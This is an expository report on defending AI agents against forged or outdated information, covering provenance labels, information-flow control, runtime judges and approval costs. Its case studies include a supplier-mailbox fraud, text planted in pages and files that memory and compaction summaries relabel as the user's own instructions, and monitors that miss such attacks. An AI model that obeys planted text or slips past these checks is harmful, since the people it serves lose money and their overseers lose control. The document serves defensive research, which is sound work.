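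Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. They buried both remarks in long conversation histories and asked each model three kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of answers that took the change into account:

| Question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
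|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 80.5 | 22.0 |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 63.0 | 23.0 |

Gemini scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall, though newer models may do better. The middle row is the most worrying for payments because these models rarely challenged a request that assumed an outdated fact, such as an employee telling the agent to use "the new account from the March email".

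Better search wouldn't fix this. The memory system LightMem retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but even when it did, it answered wrongly 99% of the time. LightMem ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, which partly explains the result. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem: the latest value was among the retrieved memories in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them.

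Chao and colleagues built a prototype that deals with the conflict when the newer remark arrives. A model decides which older entries are now out of date, and the prototype stops the agent from relying on them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

For the supplier's account number, however, the same method could help the thief. The March email is newer, so a memory that lets new information override old information would mark the genuine number as out of date. A company therefore needs a rule about who may replace a fact and a way to detect attempts to replace one.

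### A break-in discovered in April

Suppose the supplier discovers in April that a thief has had access to its mailbox since February. The company had labelled authenticated mail from known suppliers as trusted, and the March email arrived while the thief had access. In June, the employee asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent proposes a payment to the new account.

| Design | Likely result | What it depends on |
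|---|---|---|
| Label stored in March | The payment goes ahead | Nobody has gone back to change the label |
| Label recomputed when the agent reads the email | The software blocks the payment or refers it to a person | Someone recorded the break-in and its dates in April |
| Judge that receives the report of the break-in | The judge probably blocks the payment | The model connects the report to this email |
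| Judge without the report | The judge may approve the payment | The employee did ask for it |

To recompute the label, the software needs the recorded facts behind it, such as the sending address, the result of the domain check and the time of arrival.

The dates matter because the company should distrust mail from February until the supplier regained control, but not the January invoices, which it needs to find the genuine account number. The arrival time should come from the company's own mail server, since the sender writes the date inside the message.

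A search by address and date finds the thief's emails, but not what people and agents made from them. An agent may have saved the account number in its memory, a clerk may have copied it into the supplier records, and another payment may already have gone out. To find these, the company needs a link from each derived item back to its sources. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues recommend recording when an agent created each memory, what it came from, how the agent transformed the source, and which later claims and tool calls relied on the result. None of the seven memory systems they compared could fully detect out-of-date entries, though three could do so indirectly or for some kinds of memory.

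Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe software that follows such links automatically. When new evidence arrives, a model identifies the entries that this evidence directly replaces, and the software marks them "superseded". An entry that relied on a superseded one is marked "needs verification". A decision based on that entry is marked "historical only", so the agent can use it to answer questions about the past but should avoid it for current ones. If several paths lead to the same entry, the strictest status applies. After the break-in, the same procedure could start from the thief's emails, flag the note in the agent's memory and find any payment based on it.

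PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, against 90% for the best alternative. But most of that gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without link-following, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each test case had only six older memories, so the model usually received the new evidence even without link-following. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, so the test didn't cover creating them, which may be the hardest part.

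The test provides clearer evidence against overwriting old entries, since a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly. After a fraud, the company has to establish which account number it had on file on which date, so it should downgrade the affected entries but keep their text.

### The gap between checking and using

Programmers have long known a faster version of this problem, the time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. A program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps in a different file under the same name before the program opens it. For a label applied in March and used in June, the gap between check and use is three months. A judge that reviews the payment shortens the gap to seconds, but a web page or a database record can still change in that time.

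Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They manually identified 56 in which an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tools caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. Merging two tools into one operation shortened the gap most. With all three remedies in place, the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The vulnerability figures count opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

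Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested browser agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning. They write the problem as

Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u),

where a is the planned action, s_c is the page when the agent checks it, s_u is the page when the agent acts, and Bind gives the button or value to which the action applies. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks.

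All ten agents failed some of the 14 cases, five of which used real websites. Three agents that selected buttons by their identity in the page's code, rather than by their screen position, could handle layout changes. None could handle changing prices or expiring passwords.

Jiang and colleagues tested remedies on one agent. A warning in the prompt made no difference. They also tried software that recorded changes to the page during planning and cancelled the action if it found any. This blocked all 14 cases over ten runs each, added less than 0.05 seconds per step, and cut the time in which a change could go unnoticed from roughly 10 seconds to 0.13. But a harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by accepting an action together with a digest of the relevant part of the page, and carrying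 it out only if the digest still matches.

A person's approval can also go out of date. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page that shows one payee when the user approves a payment, then substitutes another when the browser submits the form. It proposes recording the payee and amount at approval, comparing them with the outgoing request, and canceling the payment if they differ.

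Research on the gap in agents is still limited. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it, the studies of tool calls and browser agents described above.

### How labels get lost

A label can also be lost while the data survives. Indexing software may split a document into chunks without copying the sender's name to each one. One agent may also pass another a summary as part of an instruction, as happened in Peters-Gill and colleagues' team of agents. Long-term memory carries a similar risk, because many agents use a model to condense past sessions into short notes.

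In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that agents' memory notes often present text from a web page as the user's own habit or preference. In one set of tests with a small Qwen model, only 8.3% of attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the notes attributed information to a more trusted source than the real one. Nearly every label can therefore be lost even when few attacks lead to harmful actions.

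Filtering the notes for signs of their source afterwards didn't help, because the summary had already dropped the source. Having the model write the source into the note didn't reliably help either, since the agent could still act on the rest. The remedy was to have ordinary software store the source in a field that the model can't edit and check it before a risky tool call. The rule for each claim q in a note is

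authority(q) ≤ min { authority(o) : o supports q },

where each o is an item that the agent originally read. A claim thus gets no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the software has recorded a user's confirmation for that particular action. This is the FIDES join applied claim by claim, so one web page need not lower the standing of everything else in the note.

When the source fields were intact, no attack succeeded, and in most tests every action that users had confirmed went ahead. When 20% of the source fields were missing, still no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of the confirmed actions went ahead. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

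Coding agents can lose labels within a single session. When the conversation gets too long, the software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the summarising components of nine open-source coding agents. Four keep each message's role in a separate field, and the other five first turn the whole conversation into plain text. Planted text from a file or web page ended up in the summary as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of tests on those five, and in none of the tests on the other four.

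The difference lies in ordinary code, so developers can fix it without a better model. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares each instruction the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. A warning in the summarising model's prompt stopped only 13% to 25%.

A runtime judge has the same problem if it receives a summary that omits the source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording of a stored memory can't recover a source that an earlier step discarded. For example, a note that reads "the supplier's account number changed in March" might come from a clerk who phoned the supplier or from a thief.

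### Reconstructing lost links

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to work out after a run which untrusted inputs affected which actions. It tracks three kinds of content: content that reaches an action, even in paraphrase; content that influences the choice of action without appearing in it; and content that an agent stores and uses in a later session or passes to another agent.

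While the agent runs, NeuroTaint builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and did, and saves labels with the entries in the agent's memory. For each sensitive action, it then looks for traces of the untrusted source, first by checking for exact markers and shared strings, then by comparing meaning. If it finds none, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral.

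Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of which contained a real flow. The only earlier tracker they compared was FIDES:

| Kind of flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
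| Other flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow (false alarms) | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES 0.522, on a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. These scores overstate NeuroTaint's advantage. FIDES deliberately assumes that anything in the context may have influenced an action, so many of its false alarms follow from the guarantee it is designed to give. It also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that the version of FIDES tested didn't work properly there. The systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks that test for unsafe actions. The result for later sessions is the most relevant here, because a label that lasts for only one session can't protect an agent that reads its own notes in a later one.

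Most of NeuroTaint's misses came after repeated paraphrasing or a long path through memory. It also raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where an action only shared a topic with an untrusted source, so it might link two legitimate emails about the same invoice.

NeuroTaint works after the event, taking about a quarter of a second per run, so it can't stop the payment in June. It could help the company in April, when somebody has to list everything the thief's emails touched. A model can then review the list. Claude Opus 4.6 judged which of the 203 flows flagged by NeuroTaint were unsafe. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and only 8 of the 187 real flows. This is one of the better results for a model as judge, and the model had a record of origins to work from.

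### Keeping labels current

| Remedy | What it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the label to a hash of the content | Any edit | A corrected typo also cancels the label |
| Give the label an expiry date | Any change, but only after the date | Good labels lapse too, and someone has to renew them |
| Keep a revocation list | Sources and items that someone has reported | Someone has to maintain the list |
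| Recompute the label on reading | Any change in the facts that the software looks up | Extra lookups, and delays when one fails |

A hash detects an edited wiki page immediately, but the March email would pass the check because nobody has altered it. Hashes suit signed contracts and approved instructions better than pages that staff edit every week.

**An expiry date** removes a label even when nobody knows what went wrong. If labels on bank details lapsed after 60 days, the March email would have lost its trusted label by June. But the thief could still have been paid on an invoice due in two weeks, and someone would have to reconfirm every honest supplier's details several times a year. Derived items need expiry dates too. A summary of items that expire at times e₁ and e₂ should expire at min(e₁, e₂), or the agent could extend an old fact's trusted label by summarising it again.

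A revocation list is quick to check because most sources never appear on it. Each entry should have a start date, and an end date once the supplier is back in control. But a source isn't listed until someone discovers the problem. Between February and April, the supplier's mailbox would not have been on the list, and any payment made in those weeks would have passed the check.

**Recomputing on reading** means that the software works out a fresh label when it reads the data, using the stored origin and checking the hash, the revocation list and the current readers. This works only if the necessary evidence was kept. For instance, a mail domain may later withdraw the key used to verify its signatures, so the company has to save the result of the signature check when the email arrives. The designer also has to decide what happens when a lookup fails. Blocking the action is safer, but then a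 fault in the staff directory could hold up every payment.

None of these remedies detects a change that nobody has recorded. If the supplier closes its old account and tells only a salesperson by phone, the old account number keeps its trusted label and the payment goes to the closed account.

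## What labelling costs and what it saves

To keep a label current, developers must write code that saves the sender's address when a message arrives and more code that looks up the supplier's status when an agent acts on the message months later. A runtime judge takes less preparation, but the company pays to run it at every action. Which design is cheaper depends on how often agents reuse the same items and, even more, on how often each design interrupts a person.

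### Writing labels and policies

Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing tools. For each tool, somebody has to describe the structure of its output, write a Python function that derives the result's label from the labels of the arguments, and write a policy or pick a built-in one. An agent with 40 tools could therefore need 120 pieces of work. Microsoft and GitHub's own policies in GitHub's command-line agent are still experimental and cover only selected tools on GitHub's server.

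The code to label one tool's output can be short. In Microsoft's example for its Agent Framework, the tool that reads GitHub issues marks each issue untrusted and sets its confidentiality from the repository's visibility. The library then propagates the labels. Finding out who can add text to each source and who can read it is harder. Microsoft advises developers to skip labels if all data comes from one trusted source and goes to one trusted destination, or if the worst an agent can do is give a wrong answer.

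A company that adopts labels will have years of unlabelled mail. Software can label it in one pass if the archive kept the headers. If not, the company can mark everything untrusted, which causes no problems until an agent needs one of those emails to make a payment. The partial labels in *APPA* let the company put off the work. The software classifies a source only when a check needs the missing label, so the company pays to classify only the items that affect a decision.

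Somebody also has to maintain the rules, such as the lists of accounts and labels in GitHub's integrity filter. Maintainers can find mistakes by reading the filter's log, which records the author of each removed item and why it was removed.

Filtering also saves money, because the agent never processes the removed text. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, this can shrink the context "dramatically" on a busy public repository. GitHub gives no percentage there or in its reference documentation, but each run's summary includes a count of removed items, so maintainers can measure the effect. A judge that runs just before an action can't save this money, because the agent has already read the text.

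### One label for each tool

Labelling tools takes less work than labelling their results. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a gateway called SAMOS that uses tool labels. A developer or administrator marks the confidentiality of what each tool reads as high or low, and does the same for what it writes. Optional marks limit the tool's access to files, the network and other resources. The gateway tracks the confidentiality level of the session and blocks calls that would break the policy. Forty tools need 80 one-word confidentiality marks and no labelling functions.

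The method has trouble with a tool that reads both public and private data, such as GitHub's tool for fetching files. If the administrator marks the tool high, the gateway treats public files as secret, and if it is marked low, private files can leak. Ntousakis suggests two remedies. The tool could report the level of each file, which brings back labels for individual items. Or the developer could split the tool into one for public files and another for private ones, and rely on the agent to choose correctly.

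A mail archive has the same problem with integrity labels. If the company marked its mail search tool untrusted, a message from its own finance director would block a payment just as a stranger's would. Labelling each message by its sender's address takes more work but lets the company treat the two differently. A single label is enough for a tool that returns only one kind of data, such as the company's supplier records.

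SAMOS may also block legitimate work. Ntousakis tested it on a known attack in which a public issue contained instructions for an agent to publish private data. The gateway stopped the attack by blocking the agent from reading a private repository after it had read the public issue. The same rule would stop a developer's agent from consulting private code while investigating a public bug report. Microsoft's scheme allows the agent to read the private code and blocks it only from posting a public comment. The thesis doesn't measure how much legitimate work SAMOS would block.

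### Work lost to cautious labels

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how restrictive labels spread through a team of agents. They generated thousands of abstract tasks, each a set of tool calls that depend on one another, and marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that received anything sensitive stayed sensitive for the rest of the task. They measured the loss as

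loss = tool calls made with a sensitive label / all tool calls.

This overstates the work a company would lose, because a policy would still allow many of those calls.

In a star layout, every message goes through a central coordinator, so the coordinator picks up labels and spreads them to other agents. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the star lost about five percentage points more than a layout in which agents that depended on each other communicated directly. The gap widened as tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls.

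Adding agents reduced the loss because each agent's context keeps its labels separate from the others'. But if every agent can message every other, five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190, all of which the company has to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the loss in every layout. None of these changes eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need safe ways to relax labels.

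*APPA* keeps the restrictive label off the main agent. When the agent has to read something untrusted, the software starts a temporary copy of the agent to read it. The copy takes on the label and can return only an answer of a fixed form, such as one choice from a list. As with the restricted answers in FIDES, an attacker can still make the answer false. In tests, agents with this system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

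### The price of judging every action

A judge adds a model call, and usually a delay, to each action it reviews. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured this for a small guard model that reviews every tool call. *StateMirror* (2026) compared several large models as judges with ordinary software that checks a coding agent's tool calls against the files in its workspace. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines fixed checks on where an action came from with a model that judges some of the actions. The three used different hardware and tasks, so their figures give only a rough idea of the range:

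| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Workspace check in *StateMirror* | 0.0015 seconds per action |
| Fixed checks in *Agent-Sentry* | Under 0.01 seconds per run |
| Model judge in *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 seconds per call |
| Guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 seconds per step |
| Model judges in *StateMirror* | 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action |

The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* added about 42% to the time the main agent, GPT-5.5, took for each step. The judges in *StateMirror* used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action, whether or not anything was wrong.

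Most of this overhead is avoidable if software handles the easy cases first. *Agent-Sentry* needed its judge for only 3.1% of decisions, which cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.073 seconds. Claude Code also skips the classifier for reading files and for edits inside the project. When the slower second pass runs, it reuses nearly all the processed input from the first, according to Anthropic.

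False alarms add overhead. At Claude Code's rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 ordinary tool calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and finds another way.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) measured the drawbacks of defences against false memories when nobody is attacking. A model that judged every memory the agent retrieved added 3.0% to the tokens used. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, although none came from an attacker. As a result, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory, though this had no detectable effect on accuracy. A defence based on recorded provenance needed no model calls.

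### Tired approvers

Both designs send doubtful cases to a person, and people get worse at reviewing requests as they see more of them. Researchers call this approval fatigue. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped all permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 105 of them, the way users reviewed actions had contributed to the damage. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information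 about what the command would do to the user's files.

Users may pay more attention to questions that are less frequent and more substantial. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. Some of those rejections are probably a matter of taste, so the difference doesn't prove that users are better at spotting danger in a plan.

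*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own permission policies in advance with people who approved actions one at a time. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the policy writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the agent should do. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the true difference could be between 10 and 40 points. A security team would probably write better policies, but it would take longer.

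### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company pays a fixed cost F to write its labelling functions and policies, and then l to label each of N items once. A judge costs j for each of A actions. Labelling is cheaper when

F + N × l < A × j,

so the number of actions at which the two cost the same is

A = (F + N × l) / j.

The following numbers are invented. The company spends $6,000 on functions and policies, has a million stored emails, and pays one cent for each judgement. Its agents take 2,000 consequential actions a day.

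| How the company labels its mail | Cost per email | Total cost | Actions to break even | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software uses the headers | $0.0001 | $6,100 | 610,000 | 10 months |
| A model reads each email | $0.005 | $11,000 | 1.1 million | 18 months |
| A person reads each email | $0.50 | $506,000 | 50.6 million | 69 years |
| A person reads only the 2% that agents use | $0.50 | $16,000 | 1.6 million | 26 months |

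Software can label the whole archive cheaply, but having people read it all would cost too much. The company can afford human review if people check each email only when an agent first needs it.

Reuse can change the answer completely. Suppose each action relies on one item, and each item serves r actions, so that A = r × N. Leaving out the fixed cost, labelling is cheaper when

r > l / j.

If a person's review costs 50 cents and a judgement costs one cent, labelling an item saves money only when the item serves more than 50 actions. An email that supports one payment a month would take over four years to pass that number, while a page of payment rules that agents read before every action would pass it on the first morning.

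This saving is available only when the verdict doesn't depend on how the agent will use the item. The judge in *The Price of Safety* assessed each memory without considering the question, so it could have judged each one once and stored the verdict as a label. Instead, it rejected some memories an average of 2.4 times each. Judging the supplier's email once would not be enough, because the right verdict depends on how the agent uses it.

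The calculation changes again when it includes people's time. Let h be the cost of one human decision, b the share of actions that the label policy refers to a person, and f the share that the judge refers. Each action then costs b × h under labelling and j + f × h under judging. Labelling can recover its initial cost only if

b × h < j + f × h.

Suppose a human decision costs $1 and the judge refers 0.4% of actions. The right-hand side is then 1.4 cents, so the label policy has to refer fewer than 1.4% of actions to cost less than the judge. If it refers 2%, it costs more to run than the judge, however many actions the agents take. Cheaper labels wouldn't help, because most of the money goes on human decisions.

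The formulas leave out losses from fraud, which could exceed all the other costs. At one cent per judgement, a single $50,000 payment to a thief costs as much as five million judgements. For payments, a company should therefore care more about which attacks each design lets through than about its running costs. Running costs matter more for minor actions that are easy to undo.

### Counting approvals

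Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring the wrong cost of labels. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person before most consequential actions, so labels can save approvals by identifying the actions that no attacker could have influenced. Their paper introduces two measures of this saving. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that need a person's approval. Over n tasks,

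HITL load = the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n.

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without a person approving any actions, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when a person approves as many as it needs.

Kolluri and colleagues consider earlier comparisons unfair to labelling. Papers on FIDES and similar systems compared the protected agent's TCR@0, which counts any task that needed an approval as a failure, with the ordinary agent's TCR@∞, which assumes that every consequential action goes ahead. With GPT-5, this gives FIDES 57.1% and the ordinary agent 72.3%. When both agents are scored on the same measure, FIDES completes more tasks, with 57.1% against 35.1% when no approvals are allowed and 78.9% against 72.3% when approvals are unlimited.

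The objection is sound for companies that require approval for every consequential action. It is weaker for the many users who turn approval prompts off, because they let every action go ahead and so lose work when one is blocked.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four designs on AgentDojo:

- **Basic** asks a person before every consequential action.
- **Basic-IFC** is the same agent with labels, and asks only when an action fails the policy check.
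- **FIDES** also hides untrusted text behind variables.
- **Prudentia** adds three things to FIDES. The planning model receives the labels and policies, it has to justify revealing a variable and list the calls it will make afterwards, and it can ask the user to endorse the hidden text.

The table gives each design's HITL load, with TCR@0 in brackets:

| Model | Basic | Basic-IFC | FIDES | Prudentia |
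|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (28.0%) | 39.4 (38.4%) | 7.8 (50.3%) | 23.8 (42.5%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (24.3%) | 32.4 (35.5%) | 18.8 (50.1%) | 16.4 (59.1%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (32.8%) | 34.6 (42.5%) | 36.8 (53.2%) | 19.2 (59.4%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (35.1%) | 40.4 (43.4%) | 41.3 (57.1%) | 7.3 (72.7%) |

The paper's headline figures use different baselines. Basic labelling cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 compared with asking every time, and completed exactly the same tasks. Prudentia cut them by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES (with o4-mini) and up to 2.9 compared with Basic (with o3-mini). Prudentia did much better with GPT-5, which the headline figures leave out, needing about a seventh of Basic's approvals and completing 80.0% of tasks.

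A low HITL load can be misleading because it counts only completed tasks, so an agent that gives up on difficult tasks will seem to need little supervision. FIDES with GPT-4o needed 7.8 approvals, but it completed only 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, while Basic completed 72.2%. With the same model, Prudentia requested approval three times as often as FIDES and completed 61.4%.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that operate a web browser on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks for a comment or an upvote, and an attacker has planted instructions in a post. Attacks diverted the Basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. The agent also needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task on average. Prudentia needed no approvals and stopped every attack, while completing at least as many tasks as the Basic agent. The agent never has to read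 the attacker's post to add a comment or an upvote, so these are the easiest kind of task for a design that hides untrusted text.

Prudentia's extra planning raised the average cost of an AgentDojo task with GPT-4o to between 3.9 and 6.3 cents, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for Basic-IFC. With o4-mini, Prudentia took two to three times as many turns. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. If an approval takes a minute of an employee's time, it probably costs more than the extra processing.

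The paper doesn't compare labels with a runtime judge, because judges offer no guarantee. That comparison matters because judges such as Claude Code's are also meant to reduce approvals. With GPT-5, Prudentia still needed approval for roughly 14% as many actions as the agent that always asks, which is ten times the threshold in the invented example. A judge would probably have lower running costs, but a persuasive email can't get past labels. The tests assumed that the labels were correct and that a person approved every legitimate action. Kolluri and colleagues note that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks, because a person may still be needed to catch the model's own mistakes.

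### Endorsing the data or approving the action

Part of Prudentia's saving comes from asking the user to endorse an input instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, each of which requires a trusted context. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes tainted and the user has to approve ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can carry out all ten tasks without further approval.

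Prudentia can also proceed without asking the user to endorse untrusted text. In one task, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent judged that it would only report information and take no consequential action, so it read the text without asking, and the user made no decisions during the task.

Endorsing a text is riskier than approving each action because the user has to judge the text before knowing everything the agent will do with it. If an attacker has slipped an eleventh task into the list, the endorsement covers it too, and the policy checks then treat it as trusted. Hidden text in the email would add to the danger. With separate approvals, the extra task would produce its own prompt, naming a particular payee or recipient. A tired user might approve it anyway, but would have a chance to notice it.

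If the employee endorses the supplier's email in June to get the invoice paid, the thief's account number becomes trusted, and the agent can use it for any later payment in the same session. If the company saves the new label with the email, other agents will rely on a decision that the employee made with one invoice in mind. An approval covers one payment and leaves the email untrusted, so the next payment to that account will prompt another question. In *APPA*, an approval applies only to the exact call that the person reviewed, and the agent can't reuse it.

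A company can reduce the risk by limiting an endorsement to one task and the tools that task needs. The software should also show the user the exact text the agent will read. Neither precaution replaces a phone call to the supplier about the email.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for confidentiality. Prudentia's users have to approve each disclosure of a private document separately and can't permanently mark it as safe to share, because whether to release it depends heavily on the situation.

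## What government and company classification systems show

Prudentia's users decide on each disclosure of a private document when it comes up, whereas the US government settles most such questions in advance. Officials label information when they create it, and the label then helps determine who may read it. The system has run largely unchanged for more than seventy years, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). That is a far longer record than any labelling scheme for agents has. The office, which is part of the National Archives, inspects how agencies apply the labels.

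Classification systems are only partly comparable to trust labels for AI agents. They are mainly designed to protect secrets, so their labels don't indicate whether a document is false. They are also used by people, who can call a colleague when a label looks wrong.

### How a US document gets its label

The rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. It was still the governing order when the Oversight Office reported in August 2025. In September 2026, Lauren Harper linked to it as the current order in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

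An original classification is the first decision to protect a piece of information. Only the president, the vice president and officials with written authority may make one, and agencies reported 1,661 delegations of that authority in fiscal year 2024. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

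The official then has to mark the document, and most of the marks have a counterpart in an agent's data:

| Mark on the document | Closest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Level | Confidentiality label |
| Name or identifier of the official, and the agency | Provenance |
| Reason for classifying | The labelling rule that applied |
| Date or event when secrecy ends | Expiry date |
| Level of each portion, usually a paragraph | A label on each field |

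Classification marks on individual paragraphs let a reader quote an unclassified paragraph from a Secret report without making the new document Secret. Unclassified paragraphs begin with "(U)" in the Pentagon inspector general's report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the Signal app, which Newsweek hosts as *Pete Hegseth IG Report on Signal Scandal* (2025).

Most people who handle secrets make only derivative classifications. They summarise or copy information that is already classified and carry its marks into the new document, which they can do without original classification authority. A writer who combines several sources must list them and use the end date of the one that stays secret longest. If one source stays secret until 2031 and the other until 2040, the summary stays secret until 2040. The writer is working out by hand the join from Denning's lattice. A trusted label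 on a summary should instead expire as soon as the label on any of its sources does, which is again the more restrictive date.

The order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the items together reveal something that none reveals alone. The join has no equivalent rule, so FIDES would label a mixture of two public items public, even if a reader could work out something secret from the pair. A runtime judge that receives the finished message might detect what the combination reveals, which favours judging late, at least for secrecy.

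### What the official figures show

The last government-wide counts are for fiscal year 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original one. Nearly all the labels therefore came from people carrying over earlier labels. Harper reports that the Oversight Office stopped publishing these totals because agencies' data was too poor and inconsistent. In its 2024 inspections, for example, the office found that an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents had counted mostly email replies and forwards.

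The cost figures are no better. Agencies reported spending these amounts on investigating people for security clearances, which is only one part of the system's cost:

| Fiscal year | Reported spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | About $714 million |
| 2023 | About $300 million |
| 2024 | Just over $983 million |

The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether the earlier drops came from real cuts or different accounting. A company can't use numbers like these to estimate what its own labels would cost.

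In fiscal year 2024 the office's inspectors reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was a missing source list in a document that cited "multiple sources", so the 34% isn't the share of documents with the wrong classification level. The sample is also too small, and covers too few agencies, to give an error rate for the whole government.

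That fault matters for agent designs that record where information came from and decide later whether to trust it. People kept the document's label but not its list of sources, so a reader knows how secret it is but can't find out why, or work out a new level if one of the sources is declassified. A company would need the same kind of source record after a break-in at its supplier. Software can save the list automatically, so an agent's memory can avoid this problem.

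Written policies had faults too. Agencies explain their original classification decisions in guides that tell everyone else what to mark and how. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than 2,000 guides in use around the time Obama signed the order. The Oversight Office examined nine guides in 2024 and found eight deficient. Some lacked end dates or the level for each item, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. Another agency had a sound guide, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

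Correct labels alone don't keep data in the right place. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed security at defence contractors in fiscal year 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, inspectors had recorded 815 violations in more than 4,600 reviews, and nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information appeared on an unclassified system. A policy check before each transfer might have caught many of these spills, if the files still carried their labels.

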